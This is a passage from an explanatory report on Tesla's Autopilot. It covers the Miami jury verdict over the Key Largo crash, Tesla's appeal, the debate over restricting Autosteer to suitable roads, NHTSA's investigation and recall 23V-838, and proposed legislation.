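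But it does not refute the Post's argument about roads. Tesla wrote that Autopilot had set the 45 mph limit "based on the road type", so the car had enough information about the road to restrict its speed, and Tesla could have used similar information to keep Autosteer from switching on. The message on the display could help only if McGee read it and understood that it applied to an obstacle he had not yet seen, and his testimony suggests that he did not.

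Tesla also objected that the complaint never mentioned complacency or "Operational Design Domain", but the design domain was central by the time of the trial. The victims' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that Tesla was at fault for letting drivers use Autopilot on small roads it had not designed the system for. The plaintiffs alleged three defects: the lack of geofencing, of camera-based driver monitoring, and of automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

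### The verdict and the missing data

The trial took place in federal court in Miami in the summer of 2025. Tesla had won an earlier jury trial over a fatal crash in Riverside, California, after arguing that the car was too badly damaged for anyone to prove that Autopilot had been on. Tesla could not make that argument in Miami, partly because the plaintiffs had recovered the car's data.

Tesla had repeatedly denied having some of that evidence, including data and video from the seconds before the crash. The plaintiffs hired a forensic data expert, who found it, and they accused Tesla of hiding or losing it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there. Even if that is true, families without a federal investigation or an expert of their own may have to rely on Tesla to say what the car recorded. The Post's reconstruction of the Delray Beach crash depended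 on a Tesla log that the NTSB had published.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) writes that Judge Beth Bloom criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot out of context, in a way she called "misleading" and "manipulative". But she admitted evidence of other Autopilot crashes over Tesla's objection. She also let the jury consider punitive damages, partly because of how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, according to WSHB, a firm that writes from the defense side.

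Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told jurors that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing. "The cause is that he dropped his cellphone," Smith said. The earlier trips show that McGee could handle the intersection when he was looking, but they are weaker evidence of whether he would have kept searching for a phone at 62 mph in a car that was not steering itself. The plaintiffs' case depended on that question. Schreiber conceded that McGee had been negligent but argued that Tesla had made this kind of negligence easier, starting with the name Autopilot.

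In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third came to $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and found that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Insurance Journal called the verdict the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

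### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). It argues that McGee alone was to blame, that the car was not defective, and that the company did nothing to deserve punishment.

The fullest public statement of Tesla's side on the question of a defect is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups. Florida courts use two tests for a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect in any foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving out that design made the product unsafe. Under both tests, jurors must judge a 2019 car by the technology of 2019.

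The groups argue that geofencing, camera monitoring and braking for hazards outside the lane were not customary then, so buyers would not have expected them. They add that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that more aggressive automatic braking can make a car stop for phantom obstacles and be hit from behind. This is a serious objection to the braking theory but a much weaker one to geofencing, which would have left McGee to steer for himself. The risk-utility test also depends on whether a better design was reasonable, and an uncommon design can be reasonable.

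The plaintiffs have maintained since the trial that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla, in their lawyer Adam Boumel's words, put it on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". The jury found in their favor, and the trial judge reviewed and upheld the verdict.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, relies heavily on the Florida court's decision against Banner's family in the Delray Beach case. It argues that punitive damages are unavailable where a manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk and was less at fault than someone else. The facts of the two crashes are similar enough to make this a strong argument. But the Florida judges ruled before trial, on the evidence Banner's lawyers had put forward, whereas the Miami jury heard a full case.

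If the courts allow punitive damages at all, they must still decide whether the jury's $200 million award is too large. Florida law generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla also cites a pretrial agreement with the same multiple. The cap would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, which would cut Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. Based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above the jury's award. The plaintiffs say the agreement used the full amount.

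The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one limit, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The Washington Legal Foundation wants a ratio of no more than one to one, which would leave Tesla owing about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the latest entry is its own brief of July 9.

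## Why Autopilot was not limited to suitable roads, and what the recall changed

The Key Largo crash was one of "at least eight fatal or serious wrecks" that The Washington Post found on roads where Autopilot could not operate reliably. The reporters identified them from two federal databases, legal records and other public documents.

The Washington Post documented eight crashes on roads unsuited to Autopilot, but the true number is probably higher. To include a crash, the Post needed evidence of how severe it was, whether Autopilot was on and what kind of road it happened on. Public crash files often don't settle the last point, because companies can keep the entry on the operational design domain confidential. NHTSA, which had access to more information, analyzed 106 crashes in 2022. About a quarter of them, or some 26, seemed to result mainly from the use of Autopilot where it had limitations,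 though these included less serious crashes and ones in bad weather.

The eight crashes do not give a crash rate, and a road restriction might not have prevented all of them, since a driver looking for a phone can miss a stop sign in any car. Jalopnik's *Tesla Owners Use Autopilot Where It's Not Designed To Work* went further than the Post when it wrote that Tesla's decision not to limit Autopilot had "led to" the crashes. The cases do show that the warning in the manual did not keep drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. NHTSA later described a crash of this kind in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer that an attentive driver would have seen in time, and someone died.

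### How a car can refuse a road

Geofencing starts with the car's position, usually from satellites. The car matches that position to a road on a stored map and looks up the road's class, such as controlled-access highway or local street. The software then allows or refuses the feature according to the class. It has to repeat the check throughout the trip, and it must warn the driver and hand back the steering before the permitted road ends. This can fail if the map is out of date or if the car fails to distinguish a highway from the service road beside it.

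Ford and General Motors go beyond this by mapping the permitted highways in detail. According to the Post, some companies' high-definition maps can also alert the car to hazards ahead. Because the Ford and GM systems are hands-free, the case for limiting them is stronger than the case for limiting Autopilot. But to keep Autosteer off rural roads and city streets, Tesla would have needed only each road's class, which ordinary navigation maps contain.

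Steven Cliff, who led NHTSA until 2022, told the Post that Tesla could easily restrict the system. "The Tesla knows where it is," he said. "It has navigation." Cliff was not a Tesla engineer, but Tesla's statement that Autopilot had limited the Key Largo car's speed "based on the road type" supports his claim. Tesla did not say whether the car identified the road type from a map or its cameras, or how reliably it identified controlled-access highways. The statement therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a restriction was feasible in 2019.

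The evidence is better for later cars. In its December 2023 recall filing, Tesla promised additional checks on drivers "while using the feature outside controlled access highways". Those checks required the software to detect whether the car was on such a highway. Tesla delivered the update over the air without adding equipment, although some of the changes depended on a car's existing hardware. According to the filing, Autosteer would also sound an alert and not switch on if conditions were unsuitable. By the end of 2023, Tesla therefore had the road information and a way to stop Autosteer from switching on, but it did not use that information to block Autosteer.

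In a 2022 deposition that Reuters first reported, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of Autopilot, identified some conditions for switching the feature on, including the presence of lane lines. But he said he was unaware of any document describing limits on where and under what conditions it could operate. The owner's manual contained such limits, so he may have been thinking of internal engineering documents. If so, he still knew of no document that made the manual's advice a requirement for his engineers.

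### Tesla's argument for driver choice

After a fatal crash in 2018, Tesla told the NTSB that design limits would be inappropriate because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This has some logic, because at Level 2 the driver supervises everything the car does and can judge traffic, weather and road works that a map does not show. A rule based on road class would also prevent an attentive driver from using Autosteer on a straight, empty, well-marked rural road.

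Tesla went further in its 2023 reply, writing that its customers were "far safer" for having the choice of when to use Autopilot, and that the system, "when used properly", had safety benefits "on all road classes". It called withholding such systems from a wider public "morally indefensible". If Autosteer prevented more crashes on ordinary roads than it caused, restricting it there would do harm.

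The crash figures in the reply cannot settle this because they combine all types of road. In the MIT sample that Goodall used, only 7% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits below 55 mph. Suppose Autopilot's crash rate on those roads was twice its rate on faster ones. Its overall rate, as a multiple of the rate on faster roads, would be:

0.93 + 0.07 × 2 = 1.07

If the rate on the slower roads was instead five times as high, the result would be:

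0.93 + 0.07 × 5 = 1.28

The second overall rate is only about 20% higher than the first, even though the crash rate on slower roads is two and a half times as high. Tesla would need to publish separate figures for each type of road, with and without Autopilot, to support its claim.

The words "when used properly" also exclude the drivers in dispute. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, told Fortune (2024) that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little to do. She said a driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away" mentally. If she is right, better driver monitoring cannot fully replace a limit on where the system works. Tesla could have set such a limit without removing all of the car's help, by switching off Autosteer on unsuitable roads and leaving automatic emergency braking in place.

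### The NTSB's appeals and NHTSA's answer

The dispute over road limits goes back to Joshua Brown's crash in May 2016, when his Model S drove under a tractor-trailer crossing his path in Williston, Florida. NHTSA closed its investigation without seeking a recall, though it criticized how Tesla marketed Autopilot, according to AgriNews (2023). In 2017, the NTSB instead recommended limits on where drivers could switch on such systems.

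Less than three years after Brown's death, Jeremy Banner died in much the same way in Delray Beach. CleanTechnica's *Washington Post Asks Why Tesla Autopilot Can Be Used In Places Where* (2023) recounts that the NTSB's 2020 report on that crash faulted NHTSA for the first time, for having no way to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In 2021 the board asked NHTSA for safeguards and minimum performance standards.

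That August the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, appealed directly to Elon Musk to act on the recommendations from four years earlier. She said he never replied. Her predecessor, Robert Sumwalt, said Musk had once hung up on him. In an October 2023 interview with the Post, Homendy argued that the Brown crash should have led NHTSA to write enforceable rules about where Tesla's technology could operate.

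NHTSA answered that it would be too complex and resource-intensive to verify that drivers used systems like Autopilot only in the conditions they were designed for, and that this might not fix the problem. It preferred to focus on keeping drivers engaged. Homendy criticized this answer, saying that agencies and companies often call the NTSB's requests impossible until more people die.

NHTSA's point about complexity has some merit if a rule has to cover the whole operational design domain. Regulators would need to define and test limits for rain, glare, hills, curves and road works, and each carmaker's system would differ. A rule that only restricted use to controlled-access highways would be far simpler, and Ford and GM had already shown that carmakers could enforce such a limit.

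NHTSA had better grounds for doubting that road limits would be enough. Its investigation began with Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles, which can happen on an interstate, where Tesla meant drivers to use Autosteer. Such limits would also do little to prevent the 145 crashes in the agency's later review in which a car lost grip, for example on a wet road. NHTSA did not break down the review's 211 frontal collisions by type of road, so outsiders cannot estimate how many a restriction might have prevented. Still, a restriction would have kept Autosteer off in the crashes that killed Brown and Banner, and each man would have had to steer as he approached the truck.

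Cliff told the Post that regulators can seem too cautious and that moving from data collection to a final rule can take years. Without a rule, NHTSA had to treat Autopilot's weaknesses as a possible defect.

### What the investigation led to

NHTSA's investigators compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems by questioning the makers and driving the cars. They called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on Autopilot's use. If a driver tried to adjust the car's course by hand, Autopilot resisted and then turned off Autosteer, whereas other systems paused their steering and resumed it once the driver had finished. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from helping to steer. The investigators also objected to the name Autopilot, since rivals mostly used more modest words such as "assist" or "team".

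NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency judged that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on December 12, 2023, two days after the Post's article on unsuitable roads, but the article did not prompt it. Tesla had met with NHTSA several times between October 16 and December 4 to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions. It decided on the recall on December 5, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and by December 7 it was installing the new software in cars at its factories.

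The filing describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Drivers might stop supervising the car, fail to notice that Autosteer had switched off, or fail to recognize that they were using it where it worked less well. In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency matched each problem with Tesla's solution:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
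|---|---|
| Drivers do not realize that Autosteer is off while cruise control stays on | An optional setting turns off both when the driver overrides the steering, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can switch on Autopilot off-highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls, such as stop signs, off-highway |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments of use |
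| Drivers stop supervising during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings are not prominent enough | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

NHTSA had identified off-highway use as a problem, but the recall still let drivers use Autopilot off highways. In Key Largo, where George McGee passed a blinking light and a stop sign, the stricter checks might have warned him earlier. They would probably have helped Banner less, because the stop sign at Delray Beach faced the truck. The closer monitoring when a driver first turns on Autosteer is more relevant to his crash, since his car stopped detecting his hands about two seconds after he switched it on.

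NHTSA accepted these terms partly because it could not just order Tesla to geofence Autosteer. No federal standard specified where a Level 2 system could operate, so the agency had no violation to cite. If a carmaker refuses to recall a car that NHTSA considers defective, a panel must decide whether to force a recall, as E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains, and the company can then fight the decision in court. A voluntary recall is quicker, but the manufacturer proposes the remedy. Safety experts saw this recall as a compromise, according to Hawkins's *Tesla’s huge recall will make it harder*, and Tesla had probably resisted changing the system's basic design.

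### Whether the update worked

NHTSA closed the original investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened another the same day into whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists among its subjects the use of Autopilot "in environments the system is not designed for". By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally turned off Autosteer. The record lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

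The 20 crashes after the recall may represent an improvement. They occurred over roughly four and a half months, or between four and five a month, whereas NHTSA's review of the year to August 2023 had found 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. The lower rate does not show that the update worked, because the update reached cars in stages and NHTSA's count was preliminary. The agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, which would allow a proper comparison.

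NHTSA's other concerns were about the update itself. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the new steering-override setting in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring at the start of use. It had issued separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why the recall had not included them.

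Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". That view is plausible because, according to the recall filing, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and acted "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the update by January 2026. That figure counts installations and is little evidence of how drivers behave, particularly because one of the five changes is optional. In October 2025, CBT News still described Autopilot as under investigation, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the remedy since then.

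### Proposed limits and the end of Autopilot in new American cars

In December 2025, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Stay in Your Lane Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would require what the NTSB had long asked for. According to congress.wiki's summary, manufacturers would have to define the operational design domain of each driving automation system, submit the definition to NHTSA and publish it. They would also have to keep the system from operating outside that domain. Under such a law, Tesla could not have told drivers that Autosteer was for controlled-access highways and still let them use it elsewhere.

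The bill would still let each company define its own domain, so a manufacturer could escape most of the bill's effect by declaring a very broad one, although it would then have to defend that claim in public. Hawkins reported that the bill would cover Level 2 systems and seemed to be aimed at Tesla. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act*. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a rival House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would put a definition of operational design domain into federal law but covers only Levels 3 to 5. It would therefore not have applied to Autopilot.

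Before Congress acted, Tesla dropped Autosteer from new American and Canadian cars on January 22, 2026, CBT News reported, leaving Full Self-Driving at $99 a month as the alternative. Electrek (2026) interpreted this as Tesla, under pressure over demand and profits, charging for a feature that had been standard for nearly seven years. Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thought the likelier reason was California's threat to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days because the name Autopilot was misleading. A California judge had ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. Neither explanation concerns the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

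The change also did not affect older cars, and Tesla kept Autopilot in some other countries. In March 2026, Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* web page for the United Arab Emirates still listed Autopilot as standard on every new car.

For new American cars, the debate now concerns Full Self-Driving. Tesla built it for city streets as well as highways, so banning it from certain classes of road would make little sense, but it can still encounter conditions it handles badly. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether Full Self-Driving could detect when fog, glare or similar conditions had impaired its view, and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. That analysis covers more than 3 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal. A separate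 investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations, including at least six cases in which cars using Full Self-Driving ran red lights and hit other vehicles.
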